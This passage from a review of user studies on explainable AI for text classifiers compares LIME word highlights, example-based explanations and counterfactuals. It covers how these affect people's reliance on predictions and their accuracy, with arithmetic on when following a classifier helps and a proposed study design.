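When the forest disagreed with participants who had been right on their own, those using LIME over-relied on it, giving up the right answer more often than they kept it. In the ten cases of over-reliance, three participants admitted having little idea of the answer and three agreed with the explanation. The other four accepted the prediction even though they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words were meaningless.

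Chen and colleagues describe several ways people's intuitions led them to reject a prediction. Some participants had a strong view of the answer, such as one who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored a prediction of low income. Others disagreed with how the forest seemed to treat a feature. For example, one noticed that LIME had highlighted "university" but not "adjunct". Some saw signs that the forest was unreliable for this kind of case, especially when it had got both similar examples wrong.

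Highlights interfered with reading because they appear on the text itself. One participant described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading. Examples sit below the text, so people could form a view before looking at them. People could also learn from the examples. One participant knew little about an organisation mentioned in a biography, and learned from a similar example that the organisation had to do with teaching.

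But the examples also included the true answers for similar cases, which LIME did not. The forest got both examples wrong in 10 of the 39 decisions where its prediction for the biography was wrong, and in none of the 65 where it was right. Participants reached the correct answer in 9 of those 10 decisions and in 10 of the other 29 (34%), compared with 23% for LIME. Much of the advantage may therefore come from seeing the forest's mistakes. Generated examples can't show such mistakes because nobody has labelled them, but a highlighted text could come with the classifier's error rate on similar texts.

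The unusual number of errors in the study also affects the results. The forest is right on 75.4% of biographies in general, so a person who accepted every prediction would be right equally often. If participants had behaved the same way at that error rate, their accuracy would have been about 76% with examples and 73% with LIME. The study is good evidence about how people reason, but 13 people per task is too few to give more than weak evidence about how much they gain.

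People can find it harder to overrule an AI when they like its explanations. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) tested 136 people on questions about short passages, with an AI whose answers were right half the time. Participants who trusted the AI more, or were more satisfied with its explanations, tended to do worse. Highlights from integrated gradients got the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust. The group that saw them had the highest scores, but the differences in performance between groups were not significant. Distrust was bound to help in this study because the AI was wrong so often.

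### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also understand an explanation and still draw conclusions from it that do not follow. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 members of the public, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The study used no texts or word highlights. Its models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, used medical measurements such as glucose and body mass index. Participants saw a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of how two features change the prediction, a counterfactual sentence, and the model itself as a formula or tree.

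For each form of explanation, participants judged one statement they could settle from the explanation and one they could not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". On the first kind, 85% were correct with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. On the second kind, participants did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% correctly chose "cannot infer", compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Those who got the second kind wrong were more confident than those who got it right.

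A counterfactual that changes glucose and body mass index does not show that these are the two most important features, and a bar chart of importance does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk. With text, someone might similarly conclude from the counterfactual "the desserts were very good." that "bland" is the word that matters most to the Yelp network, or assume that a dark word supports the label when the heatmap doesn't distinguish positive from negative scores. This study did not test how often people make these mistakes with text, but the distortions that Schuff and colleagues found in coloured words give no reason to expect them to be rare.

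### Why the results conflict

The same change in behaviour can look like success in one study and failure in another. If a classifier is right on a share a of cases with two possible labels, and people follow it on a share t of cases regardless of whether it is right, their accuracy is

a·t + (1 − a)(1 − t)

If an explanation makes people follow the classifier ten percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 10 × (2a − 1) points, where a is the classifier's accuracy. The gain is 7.4 points with the 87% accurate classifier in Lai and Tan's hotel study, 2.5 points in the income task of Chen and colleagues, and zero if the classifier is right half the time. Highlights that only persuade people to follow the classifier will therefore do well in the hotel study and badly where errors are common, even if people understand the classifier equally well in both cases.

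The results also depend on how well people can do the task unaided. Most readers can tell whether a film-review sentence is positive, so they can match an accurate classifier without looking at the explanation. They can hardly tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, so an explanation could help them more, but they have little basis for judging whether it makes sense. Classifying biographies falls between the two in difficulty. Participants knew enough to object to a prediction, and examples gave them grounds for objecting.

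Even within one study, the result depends on whether people can see the explanation. In the editing task, integrated gradients raised the share of flipped labels from 15.0% to 23.6% while the highlights were visible, but only from 12.4% to 13.6% in the test, when they were hidden. Which result matters depends on the user. Someone appealing the removal of a comment can see the explanation. A developer who wants to predict decisions on future texts has to remember what they learned from earlier explanations, and some of Hase and Bansal's students found that hard after only 16 examples.

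A direct comparison would test highlights and examples on the same classifier and texts, with true labels shown in both conditions or in neither. Participants would predict the classifier's outputs for edited texts on which it is often wrong, with the explanation in view for some texts and not for others. If participants' accuracy is about 65%, the study would need roughly 1,400 independent answers for each form of explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Hase and Bansal had 190 answers for LIME on text and 230 for Decision Boundary.
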